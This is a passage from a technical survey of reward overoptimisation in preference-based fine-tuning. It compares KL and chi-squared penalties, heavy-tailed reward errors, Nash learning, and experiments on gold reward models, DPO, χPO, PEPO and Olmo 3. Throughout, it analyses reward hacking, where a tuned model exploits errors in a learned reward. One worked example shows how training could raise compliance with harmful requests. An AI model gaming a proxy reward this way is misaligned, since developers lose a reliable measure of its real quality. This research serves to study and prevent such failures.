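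The second prompt causes the trouble because its learned reward is low and no training can change that. A developer can remove such differences between prompts by subtracting the base model's average reward on each prompt, which leaves every comparison between models unchanged. In this problem, doing so raises the correlation from 0.5 to 1.

Measuring rewards within prompts can also expose a misleadingly high correlation. Suppose the two responses to an easy prompt have true rewards of 10 and 11, the two responses to a hard prompt have 0 and 1, and the learned reward swaps the values within each pair. If the base model gives all four equally often, the overall correlation is 0.98, because the learned reward correctly separates easy prompts from hard ones, but the correlation within prompts is −1. A model that always picks the response with the higher learned reward does worse than the base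 model by 0.5 on both prompts. The bound is still valid, since it allows for a loss of 0.51, but a correlation of 0.98 makes fine-tuning look far safer than it is.

For single-turn responses and a flexible enough network, a positive correlation within prompts is sufficient for improvement. The chi-squared penalty, as defined earlier, has an optimum that multiplies each base probability by 1 + (r̂ − average r̂)/(2β), as long as no probability reaches zero. The change in average true reward is then exactly

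Cov(r, r̂) / (2β),

where the covariance is within prompts. A developer who knows only that this covariance is positive can be sure of a gain if β is large enough to keep every probability above zero. In the wrong-reward example the covariance is 0.181, which gives the gain of 0.090 in the table. A positive covariance is not enough under the KL penalty, as the KL-tuned model in the same table shows.

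### Tasks with many steps

Some models act over many steps, for example by calling tools and reading the results. A natural penalty for such a model measures how far its choice at each step diverges from the base model's and averages this over the steps. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such a penalty cannot guarantee improvement. For any penalty in a broad family that includes the KL and chi-squared divergences, and any way of scaling it chosen in advance, they construct an environment in which a policy scores higher than the base policy on the learned reward minus the penalty but earns less true reward.

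The construction relies on small changes that add up. Suppose an agent starts in a good state, and at each step the base policy has a 1% chance of moving to a bad state it can never leave. If the tuned policy raises this chance to 2%, the KL divergence of each choice is only 0.004, but the chance that the agent is still in the good state after 100 steps falls from 37% to 13%. If the learned reward ranks the bad state above the good one, the increase in learned reward outweighs the small penalty.

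Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the divergence between the states and actions that the two policies visit over a whole run. For a chat model that receives a prompt and writes one response, this is the same as the usual penalty. The KL version also matches the usual penalty when training treats each token as a separate step and adds up the penalties, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The distinction matters when a tool or a user replies unpredictably.

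### Errors with heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed over the base model's responses, a model can have an arbitrarily high average learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

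For example, suppose the chance that a base model's response has a learned reward above t is 1/t³. About one response in a trillion then has a learned reward above 10,000. A tuned model that gives such responses once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves like its base, has an average learned reward about 15 higher and a KL divergence from the base of 0.02. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t) instead, raising the frequency of responses with rewards above 10,000 to one in a thousand would require a KL divergence of about 10.

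The tuned model in this example gives almost the same answers as its base 99.9% of the time. If true rewards span a range of 2, its true value can differ from the base model's by at most 0.002. This is consistent with the corollary of Kwa and colleagues, which covers light-tailed true rewards. As the KL divergence approaches zero, the average true reward approaches a value no higher than the base model's, while the average learned reward grows without limit. The "catastrophe" in the paper's title is this lack of improvement, and the theorem does not show that the model falls below its base. That would require the favoured responses to be extraordinarily bad. For instance, a true reward of −10,000 for those responses would lower the average by 10.

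Heavy tails also break the exact guarantee's premise that the KL-penalised objective has a maximum, because a model can always gain more learned reward with a negligible increase in the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues note that the models in their proof are one family among many that score well, and that the outcome would depend on how training proceeds. They add that a bounded reward prevents the problem, although clipping can introduce errors if the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as they are in financial trading. A limit on the chi-squared divergence would also exclude the model in the example, whose coverage coefficient is about a million.

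Tuning gives much better results when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward r. The exact KL-penalised solution weights each response by e^((r + error)/β), which is e^(r/β) times e^(error/β). If the error is independent of r and e^(error/β) has a finite average, that factor cancels out of the average true reward, so the tuned model does exactly as well, on average, as a model tuned on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that under these conditions the average true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero, if the true reward has no upper limit.

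This result depends mostly on the independence assumption. In the wrong-reward example, every error is bounded, so the tails are as light as they could be, yet the KL-tuned model falls far below its base because the only overestimated response is also the worst one.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, had heavy or light tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with both models, and 16,000 sequences written by Llama-7B-chat with the larger one. The smaller model's scores on random text and the larger model's scores on Llama's text were close to normally distributed, and so light-tailed. The results for the larger model on random text were ambiguous.

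They also searched for text that the larger model would score very highly. Using the best sequence they found in 1% of responses would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average learned reward by less than 0.03. These results make heavy tails an unlikely explanation for failures with those two reward models. But the search covered only a tiny part of all possible text, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think that overoptimisation in practice probably comes from errors that depend on the true reward, which also cause the loss in the wrong-reward example.

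### A guaranteed win rate when people disagree

So far we have assumed a single true reward, even if the preferences failed to measure it. Preferences can also mislead because different people want different things. A population's preferences can form a cycle even if every member has a consistent ranking.

Nash learning avoids fitting a reward. It treats training as a game between two models, each of which tries to give the response that judges prefer. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, study a version with a KL penalty for each player. In the present notation, the first player tries to raise, and the second to lower,

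G(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ beats π₂) − β · KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref).

They show that the game has a unique equilibrium in which both players use the same model, π*. A guarantee against the reference policy follows in three steps:

1. A model beats itself half the time and the two penalties cancel, so G(π*, π*) = ½.
2. At an equilibrium the second player cannot gain by switching models. Switching to the reference policy therefore cannot lower the value, and G(π*, π_ref) ≥ ½.
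3. The reference policy pays no penalty, so P(π* beats π_ref) ≥ ½ + β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref).

This is the exact guarantee with the win rate in place of the average reward. It holds for any pattern of preferences, including cycles, and applies to the base model whenever the base model is the reference policy.

Ye and colleagues prove that, with finite data, a pessimistic version of the game comes close to the equilibrium, falling short by an amount proportional to 1/√n for n comparisons. Their bound requires the data to cover the equilibrium model paired with every possible opponent. They doubt that real data meet this condition. When they used a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to write responses for training a 2-billion-parameter one, the average KL divergence between the two models was 456.

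### Why covering one good model is not enough

Three responses are enough to show why, outside the Bradley-Terry model, no single-policy guarantee is possible for finding a model that no rival beats.

Suppose the data policy gives a and b half the time each and never gives c. Judges are evenly split between a and b. Two problems are consistent with everything the data could show:

| Comparison with c | First problem | Second problem |
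|---|---|---|
| a against c | a wins 75% | c always wins |
| b against c | c always wins | b wins 75% |
| Model that no rival beats | always a | always b |

In both problems the unbeaten model has a coverage coefficient of 2, which is nearly as good as coverage gets. But the developer can never learn which problem they face by collecting more comparisons of a with b. The safest choice is to give each response a third of the time. In each problem, that choice wins only 42% of the time against some rival, and every other choice does worse in at least one of the two problems.

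The Bradley-Terry model rules out this situation, because a tie between a and b means they have equal rewards and so do equally well against c. The impossibility result also applies only to unknown rivals, so pessimistic training on the base model's own responses can still guarantee a win rate of nearly half against the base model.

### Winning most comparisons while lowering average welfare

A win rate ignores the size of gains and losses across people, just as it does across responses. Suppose a tuned model makes 60% of people better off by 1 unit and the other 40% worse off by 5, and everyone prefers the model that leaves them better off. The tuned model wins 60% of comparisons, but the average change is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4.

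Noisy choices can reveal some of this harm. If each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model on the same scale, people who gain 1 choose the tuned model 73% of the time, and people who lose 5 almost never do. The tuned model's win rate is then 44%, and the guarantee of Nash learning would exclude it. But the logistic function flattens out, so if all the gains and losses were three times as large, the win rate would rise to 57% even though the average change would fall to −4.2.

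In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how far a method's average utility can fall short of the best achievable. In their model, each person assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(k · (u(y₁) − u(y₂))), where a larger k means more consistent choices. They divide the highest average utility of any model within a given KL divergence of the reference policy by the average utility that the method achieves with unlimited data. The method's distortion is the value of this ratio in the worst case.

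The distortion of Nash learning is at most

D = (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

whatever the population, the reference policy or the KL limit. If people choose the worst response over the best 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and D is 2.34. Gölz and colleagues also prove that no method can do better in the worst case if each person judges only one pair.

This result compares Nash learning with the best model near the reference policy. The reference policy itself also lies within the KL limit, so Nash learning keeps at least 1/D of its average utility, or 43% at k = 4.6. That leaves room for a substantial loss, and a small example shows that losses do occur:

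| Response | Utility for a quarter of people | Utility for everyone else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| b | 0 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

At k = 4.6, b wins 54% of comparisons although a has the higher average utility. If the base model gives each response half the time, its average utility is 0.20. RLHF and Nash learning both move probability towards b, so both do worse than the base model at every β, and their average utility approaches 0.15 as β approaches zero. This happens even though the data are unlimited and the base model covers both responses perfectly.

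### How RLHF can do much worse

The distortion can grow exponentially with k for both RLHF and DPO. Gölz and colleagues use a population in which a small minority values response b at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 1/k and b at 0. The reference policy splits its probability between a and b and almost never gives c, but almost all the comparisons in the data involve c.

The minority nearly always choose b over c. The majority choose c over a almost as reliably as they choose c over b, so b beats c slightly more often than a does, and the fitted reward ranks b above a. The KL limit lets the model give c only rarely, so RLHF puts nearly all of the model's probability on b.

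Their theorem compares this outcome with the best model within the KL limit, which nearly always answers a. But in this construction RLHF also does worse than the reference policy. At k = 4.6, the average utility is about 0.14 for the reference policy and 0.09 for RLHF. At k = 10, it is 0.05 for the reference policy and less than a hundredth of that for RLHF. Nash learning would improve on the reference policy here, because it takes account of how often a beats b, which is about two-thirds of the time at k = 4.6.

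The exponential loss depends on a mismatch between the data and the reference policy, which also caused problems for the finite-data theorems. If the data can contain some pairs of responses far more often than others, in patterns that independent draws would not produce, no function of k limits the distortion of RLHF. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the reference policy wrote the data and a KL limit applies. Without a KL limit, their proof implies that RLHF keeps at least 1/D of the data policy's average utility, because RLHF then picks the response with the highest average win rate against the data policy, and that win rate is at least 50%.

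The two-response example also shows why a better algorithm cannot close the remaining gap with the same data. In a second possible population, everyone values a at 0.50 and b at 0.534. At k = 4.6, b again wins 54% of comparisons, so if each person judges one pair, the data look the same as before. Moving towards b lowers average utility in the first population and moving towards a lowers it in the second, so only a method that returns the base model is safe in both.

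We could distinguish the two populations by collecting several judgements from each person. In the first, a quarter of people would choose *a* nearly every time, while in the second, everyone would choose *b* slightly more often than *a*. RLHF and Nash learning pool the comparisons regardless of who made them, so neither would use this information.

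## Controlled experiments in which the true reward is known

To test whether training lowers the true reward, researchers need a true reward they can measure. They often use a large reward model, called the gold model, and treat its scores as the true reward. A smaller reward model learns from preference pairs, and the language model trains only on the smaller model's scores. Because the gold model can score any response, researchers can track both the learned and true rewards as the tuned model moves away from its base.

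In the cleanest version, the gold model also labels the pairs, so the smaller model's errors come from limited data or capacity, not from judges whose preferences differ from the gold model's scores.

### Falling from the peak and falling below the start

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). According to the summary in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, then levelled off or fell as the divergence kept growing.

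Work on overoptimisation usually focuses on the peak of this curve, but a tuned model becomes worse than its base only later, when the curve falls below its starting height. Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses from the base model, shows the difference between these two points in the wrong-reward example, where response C is rare and bad but has a learned reward of 5.

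| N | Learned reward | True reward | KL divergence from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.48 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 3.54 | −0.27 | 2.52 |

The true reward peaks at N = 5. At N = 30, about a quarter of the batches contain C, and the true reward has fallen back to its starting value. The learned reward rises throughout, so it doesn't indicate either point.

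The distance between the two points depends on the shape of the curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. A simple curve that rises and then falls is

gain = d · (a − b · d),

where a and b are positive constants. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. With a slower decline, gain = d · (a − b · log d), the factor is e², or about 7.4. In the three-response example, it is only about 2. Knowing where the peak is therefore does not tell a developer how much further the model can move before it becomes worse than its base.

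### How the useful distance grows with preference data

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find a clean rule for its effect. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model. Every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons, any tuned model whose average KL divergence from the base is at most K satisfies

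gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The minimum combines two separate limits:

1. **Distance.** Very good responses are rare under the base model, so a model that stays close to its base cannot give them often. With normally distributed rewards, a KL divergence of K raises the average reward by at most σ√(2K), even if the developer knows every reward exactly.
2. **Data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The developer has no information about the rest, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The best the developer can do is choose the highest-reward response among those compared, which limits the gain to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

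Aouad and colleagues also construct a case that comes within a constant factor of this limit. They recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM). Under this rule, the KL divergence can increase by about 2.3 when there are ten times as many comparisons, which corresponds to about ten times as many candidates in best-of-N sampling.

More data brings diminishing returns. If p is 0.001, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit on the gain from 1.3σ to 3.6σ. Another 500-fold increase raises it only to 5.0σ. Developers cannot use the formula to calculate a specific safe distance, because nobody knows p for a real set of prompts.

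The theorem limits the gain but does not imply that the true reward will fall. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, the learned reward of each response is its expected true reward given the comparisons. The tuned model's learned and true rewards are therefore equal when averaged over the true rewards that remain possible given the data. Since the base model always satisfies the limit on K, the best model under that limit cannot be worse than the base on average, however large K is. With this learned reward, one noisy win would normally raise C's estimate only part of the way from the prior average. The tuned model can therefore fall below the base on average only if the learned reward overstates the evidence in the data, as the maximum-likelihood estimate of C does.

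Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold model. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chat dataset, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. They used best-of-N sampling and exponential tilting instead of training the language model. Exponential tilting reweights the sampled responses as the exact KL-penalised solution would.

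With the smallest reward model and error-free labels, a function of √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a function of √M. Drawing the labels from the Bradley-Terry model instead changed 33.6% of them, but √(log M) still explained about 95–96% of the variation. Functions of √(log M) and log M fit the results about equally well, with log M slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels.

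These fits support the predicted height of the peak, but they do not test how far from the base model the peak lies or when the gold reward falls below its starting value. The conditions were also favourable, because the reference policy had written all the compared responses. Best-of-N sampling never makes a response more than N times as likely as under the base model, whereas training a language model has no such built-in limit.

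The assumption of normally distributed rewards also failed on all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, where the gold rewards had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. The loss could therefore be larger than the simplified model suggests when the learned reward overestimates a rare response.

### Comparing penalties under a known reward

Laidlaw and colleagues used a gold model to compare penalties in full reinforcement learning. Their base model was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on the demonstrations in AlpacaFarm, a public dataset of instructions and responses. A 70-million-parameter model trained on AlpacaFarm's preference pairs supplied the learned reward, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model served as the gold model. The gold model did not label the pairs, so the learned reward could also differ from the true reward because the preferences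 measured something else.

They trained the language model with PPO, using nine weights for each penalty and five random seeds for each weight. The base model's true reward was 16.37. Without a penalty, the median fell to 9.16. The medians with a penalty were:

| Weight on the penalty | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 8.80 | 9.20 |
| 0.00025 | 9.48 | 14.05 |
| 0.0008 | 8.84 | 16.94 |
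| 0.0025 | 14.22 | 16.84 |
| 0.008 | 12.73 | 16.71 |
| 0.025 | 16.81 | 16.59 |
| 0.08 | 16.52 | 16.43 |
| 0.25 | 16.33 | 16.22 |
| 0.8 | 16.25 | 16.13 |

With the chi-squared penalty, the fine-tuned model beat the base model at five of the nine weights, which span a hundredfold range. It did so at only two neighbouring weights with the KL penalty. This agrees with the theory, in which a chi-squared penalty grows faster than the possible reward error as the model moves away from its base.

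The best results were much closer, at 16.94 for the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 for the KL penalty. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs across seeds (0.27). The evidence that the chi-squared penalty has a wider safe range is therefore stronger than the evidence that it achieves a higher peak.

At the two largest weights, both penalties gave medians slightly below the base model's score, by at most 0.24. In theory, the optimum at such weights is almost the same as the base model, and slightly better if the learned reward correlates positively with the true reward on each prompt. The losses probably come from imperfect optimisation or evaluation noise.

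A developer without access to the gold scores could not have identified the best weights. The recommended weight in the theorem on correlated rewards is sd(r̂) · √(1 − ρ²), where sd(r̂) is the standard deviation of the learned reward and ρ is its correlation with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tested weights from sd(r̂) down to one ten-thousandth of it, and the best chi-squared weight was about one thousandth of it. The formula gives a weight that small only if the correlation is almost exactly 1. The comparison is inexact because the formula is for a penalty on the square root of the chi-squared divergence, while the language-model runs penalised the divergence itself. Still, the experiment does not show that a developer could find a good weight from the theorem alone.

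### When the gold model and another judge disagree

Laidlaw and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini compare the models trained at the best penalty weights with the base model, using prompts from AlpacaEval. A win rate of 50% means a tie with the base model. The five models trained with the chi-squared penalty won between 52.0% and 54.0% of comparisons. The five trained with the KL penalty had a median of 51.5%, but their win rates ranged from 11.9% to 53.8%.

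The gold scores barely reflect this failure. The five KL-trained models had a median score of 16.81 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so none of them can have scored below about 16.1, which is only 0.3 below the base model. If the two evaluations used the same five models, the gold model and GPT-4o-mini rated one of them very differently.

It is unclear whether the gold reward model or AI judges are more trustworthy. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a language model directly on the gold reward because they had found that enough optimisation could exploit the gold model too. But AI judges also have biases, including a tendency to prefer longer or more polished answers. An improvement in gold reward alone is therefore weaker evidence than an improvement on both measures, especially when the gold model and the learned reward might share errors.

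The failed run also shows why a median can mislead. A developer usually deploys one trained model, so a setting that improves on the base model in four runs out of five still carries a substantial risk of failure.

### Controllers that act over many steps

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested controllers that act over many steps, unlike chat models, which answer in a single turn. They had proved that penalties on individual choices cannot guarantee improvement in such tasks, and they compared these with penalties on the states and actions visited over a whole run.

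The clearest example is a simulator in which a controller gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The controller trains on a proxy reward that prioritizes the cost of insulin, while the true reward measures the patient's health. The base policy's true reward, in thousands, was −72.6, and training without a penalty lowered it to −599. Penalties on individual choices did not beat the base policy at any of the 21 weights tested, with a best median of −73.4. A chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions reached −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward.

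In the traffic simulator, the best KL penalty on individual choices raised the score from the base policy's −2.28 thousand to −1.33 thousand. This is consistent with the theorem, which rules out only a guarantee that covers every environment.

In the insulin experiment, the controller trained with the largest chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions scored −113.3, well below the base policy from which its training started. In theory, an exact penalty this strong should have kept the controller close to the base policy. But this penalty requires an extra neural network to estimate how often each policy visits each state, and errors in that estimate may have pushed the controller away.

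### DPO and χPO on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared DPO with χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO, on summaries of Reddit posts. They started both methods from the same one-billion-parameter Pythia model and varied β and the number of epochs, or passes through the data. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with those of a baseline. The average win rates over three seeds were:

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
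|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The win rates are measured against a baseline that may not be the base model, so a win rate of 50% does not necessarily mean a tie with the base model. At β = 0.05, DPO's win rate fell from 55.8% to 38.0% with longer training. Longer training therefore made the model worse, but not necessarily worse than the base model.

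The results at β = 0.005 suggest that DPO made the model worse than its base. After four epochs, the DPO model won one comparison in 200. The base model is unlikely to win that rarely, since χPO started from the same model, stayed closer to it and won about half of its comparisons.

DPO and χPO were nearly tied at the standard settings for DPO, β = 0.05 and one epoch. χPO did better when the penalty was weaker or training lasted longer. As in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, the chi-squared term mainly made the results depend less on the choice of settings.

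The theorems help to explain why longer training harmed DPO. They describe the model that minimises the loss, and additional epochs bring training closer to that minimum. DPO's win rate peaked after about half an epoch, so stopping early protected the model from a poor minimum. The theorems do not account for the effect of stopping early.

The χPO results do not entirely match the theory either. A larger β should give more protection, but after four epochs χPO won 48.0% of comparisons at the larger β and 51.6% at the smaller one. The difference is about two standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

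A KL penalty on the model's own samples can also limit the drift. In Song and colleagues' summarisation experiments, adding this penalty to DPO reduced the KL divergence from the reference policy and raised the win rate.

### When preferred responses become less likely

Several groups have found that DPO can lower the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. The loss still decreases if the rejected response loses a larger share of its probability than the preferred one does. The freed probability goes to responses outside the pair, as in the y₃ counterexample.

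Huang and colleagues point out that this happens in their four-response example when the data contain neither of the two rare responses and training overestimates the worthless a₂. With 1,000 comparisons and β = 0.05, DPO reduces the probability of a₀ from 50% to about 4%, even though a₀ is the better response in every recorded comparison between different responses. χPO raises the probability of a₀ instead.

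The effect depends on β. With the same data and wrong reward, DPO at β = 0.1 raises the probability of a₀ to 87%. In this example, the preferred response becomes less likely only when β is below about 0.07.

A preferred response can also become less likely when training works perfectly. In the original three-response example with the true reward, A beats C in most comparisons, but the exact optimum lowers A's probability from 50% to 27% because B is better than both. A drop in a preferred response's probability therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has become worse, but it is a reason to check which responses gained probability.

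Where the lost probability goes matters most on prompts the model should refuse. Suppose a base model responds to a harmful request with a polite refusal 45% of the time, a blunt refusal 45% of the time, and compliance 10% of the time. Judges compare the two refusals and prefer the polite one. Training could lower the polite refusal to 40% and the blunt one to 5%. The DPO loss for this pair would improve because the polite refusal would now be eight times as likely as the blunt one, but compliance would rise to 55%. RLHF's penalty would include this shift, which amounts to a KL divergence of 0.78 on this prompt. Whether the penalty would be enough to prevent the shift depends on β and the learned reward for compliance.

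### DPO and PEPO against their starting models

Barla and colleagues compared each tuned model directly with the model it started from, so their win rates show whether tuning made the model better or worse. They trained Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-34B on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of other models, and evaluated them on AlpacaEval.

DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then fell significantly with all four starting models. Barla and colleagues describe a fall from the peak, but do not report that the win rate dropped below 50%. The experiment is therefore good evidence of overoptimisation, but it does not show that DPO made any of the models worse than its starting point.

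PEPO, which combines model copies trained on separate parts of the data, kept a higher win rate throughout. In a separate comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, the version of PEPO that samples whole responses won 72.7%, 68.1% and 69.1% of comparisons after one, two and three epochs. The faster version, which applies pessimism to each token, won 67.8%, 65.4% and 65.3%. The small declines after the first epoch suggest that PEPO reduces the effect of longer training but doesn't remove it.

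Barla and colleagues caution against using the loss on held-out preference pairs to stop DPO at its peak, because that loss is only loosely related to the quality of the responses the model writes. Comparing the model's new responses with the starting model's is a more direct check, but it requires new judgements at every checkpoint.

PEPO's advantage over DPO was larger for the two stronger reference models, Yi-34B and Llama-3.1-8B, which had initial win rates against GPT-4 of 27.5% and 8.6%, than for Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, which started at 4.1% and 3.5%. But the four models also differ in size, architecture and earlier training, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of a better starting point.

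PEPO also outperformed both χPO and DPO with an added supervised loss. Barla and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the policy that generated the data and the reference policy, which removes the other two methods' theoretical guarantees. They expect the gap to narrow if the starting model writes the compared responses. This is still a hypothesis for language models, but in a simulation with three responses, χPO did well when the two policies matched and failed when they differed.

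### How much pessimism works in practice

The experiments with PEPO used far less pessimism than its theorem requires. In a simulation with 20 possible answers, Barla and colleagues found that PEPO performed best with three copies, and that more copies slowed learning. The theorem would require 21 copies for a 5% chance of failure.

They also relaxed the rule for combining copies, to speed up sampling. The whole-response version in the Llama comparison used the average probability across copies minus 0.1 times the standard deviation, instead of the lowest probability. The guarantee for this rule requires a multiplier of √(L − 1), where L is the number of copies. With three copies, that is about 1.4, or 14 times the value they used. The good results support the idea of penalising disagreement, but they do not test the theorem's guarantee.

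Ensembles of separate reward models give similar results. Barla and colleagues cite experiments by Coste and colleagues (2023) in which such ensembles reduced overoptimisation. According to the subtitle of *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023), ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The theory predicts this if the reward models share some of their errors.

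## Measurements of released and deployed models against their earlier checkpoints

The controlled experiments use small models and a gold model's score in place of the true reward. Nobody has such a score for a released chat model, so developers test the model before and after preference-based fine-tuning on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and ask judges which version's responses they prefer. A benchmark with known answers can show a decline only in the skill it tests. Judges can react to anything in a response, but they tend to overlook some things.

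### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

The best-known early example of fine-tuning making a model worse at some tasks is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 in 2022 to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's, but that it did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and translation. They called this loss an "alignment tax".

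To recover the lost performance, they mixed the reinforcement-learning updates with ordinary text prediction on pretraining data. This restored much of that performance without making people like the responses less, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on some of the tests. A stronger KL penalty worked less well. The penalty limits every change to the model, harmful or not, whereas the text-prediction loss rises only when the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

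InstructGPT is GPT-3, a pretrained model, fine-tuned first on demonstrations and then on preferences. A drop in performance from GPT-3 to InstructGPT therefore combines the effects of both stages, and only the second is preference-based fine-tuning.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Some open developers now publish scores for each training stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives scores after supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, after DPO on preference pairs, and after reinforcement learning. The supervised fine-tuned model is the base model here, and DPO is the preference stage. Reinforcement learning mostly rewards answers that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests, but it also includes chat prompts whose answers another language model grades.

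The table tracks two models with seven billion parameters each. The Think model writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct model answers directly. Each score is the average of three evaluation runs, and the changes are in percentage points.

| Skill and benchmark | Think: base score | Preference stage | Later RL | Instruct: base score | Preference stage | Later RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
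| Maths: MATH | 94.4 | −2.0 | +2.7 | 65.1 | +14.5 | +7.7 |
| Maths: AIME 2024 | 69.6 | +5.0 | −3.0 | 6.7 | +16.8 | +20.8 |
| Maths: AIME 2025 | 57.6 | +5.1 | +1.9 | 7.2 | +13.2 | +12.1 |
| Maths: OMEGA | 37.8 | +2.7 | +4.5 | 14.4 | +8.4 | +6.1 |
| Reasoning: BigBenchHard | 84.1 | −0.4 | +2.9 | 51.0 | +18.3 | +1.9 |
| Reasoning: ZebraLogic | 57.9 | +2.7 | +5.9 | 18.0 | +10.4 | +4.5 |
| Reasoning: AGI Eval | 77.2 | +1.9 | +2.4 | 59.2 | +4.8 | +0.4 |
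| Coding: HumanEvalPlus | 88.2 | +3.2 | −1.5 | 69.8 | +3.1 | +4.3 |
| Coding: MBPP+ | 63.2 | −0.2 | +1.7 | 56.5 | −0.6 | +4.3 |
| Coding: LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | +7.3 | +0.1 | 20.0 | −1.2 | +10.7 |
| Exact instructions: IFEval | 77.9 | −2.0 | +12.3 | 81.7 | +0.3 | +3.6 |
| Exact instructions: IFBench | 30.0 | −1.7 | +13.3 | 27.4 | +1.9 | +3.0 |
| Knowledge: MMLU | 74.9 | −0.1 | +3.0 | 67.1 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
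| Knowledge: PopQA | 20.8 | +3.9 | −1.0 | 16.5 | +4.2 | −6.6 |
| Knowledge: GPQA | 45.8 | +2.8 | −2.4 | 30.0 | +7.9 | +2.5 |
| Chat: AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | +6.7 | +1.5 | 21.8 | +21.5 | −2.4 |
| Safety | 65.8 | +1.9 | +3.0 | 89.5 | +0.4 | −2.3 |

The preference stage raised 61 of 74 scores and lowered 13. This count also includes the two 32-billion-parameter models and three tool-use tests run only on the Instruct models. Many of the gains were on questions with known answers, so a judge's preference for a particular style cannot explain those gains.

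Some of the losses are real too. The developers measured how much each benchmark score varies between repeated runs of the same model. The standard deviation for MATH is only 0.25 points, so chance in sampling the answers doesn't explain the Think model's 2.0-point drop. Its drops on MMLU, MBPP+ and BigBenchHard are too small to distinguish from no change.

The clearest pattern among the losses is that both Think models got worse at following exact instructions, such as word limits, during the preference stage. The larger model's IFEval score fell by 3.3 points according to one table in the report and by 1.4 according to another. Reinforcement learning directly on such instructions then more than made up the loss. The larger Instruct model lost 3.2 points on safety in the preference stage and regained only 0.6.

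The Instruct model gained more than the Think model and usually started from a lower score. The two models also trained on different preference data, so this does not show that weaker base models benefit more.

### Preference pairs without a judge

Few of these results reflect human preferences. For the Think models, the preferred response in each pair came from Qwen3 32B, a strong model, and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker model in the same family. The developers assumed the stronger model's response was better, without having a judge compare the two.

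The base model wrote neither response in each pair, so the theorems that assume it generated the data do not apply. DPO still improved the model, and an experiment on a development version shows that the contrast between the paired responses mattered. The base model averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks, compared with 72.9 after DPO on the full pairs and 64.5 after further supervised training on the preferred responses alone, which lowered the score on every benchmark.

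In the Olmo experiment, training the model to imitate the preferred responses made it worse, even though the model that wrote them averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks. The developers suspect that the base model had already learned from better demonstrations. Experiments on regularised preference optimization combined DPO with a supervised loss on the preferred responses. Adding that loss could therefore do harm in the Olmo setting, although the Olmo experiment did not test it together with DPO.

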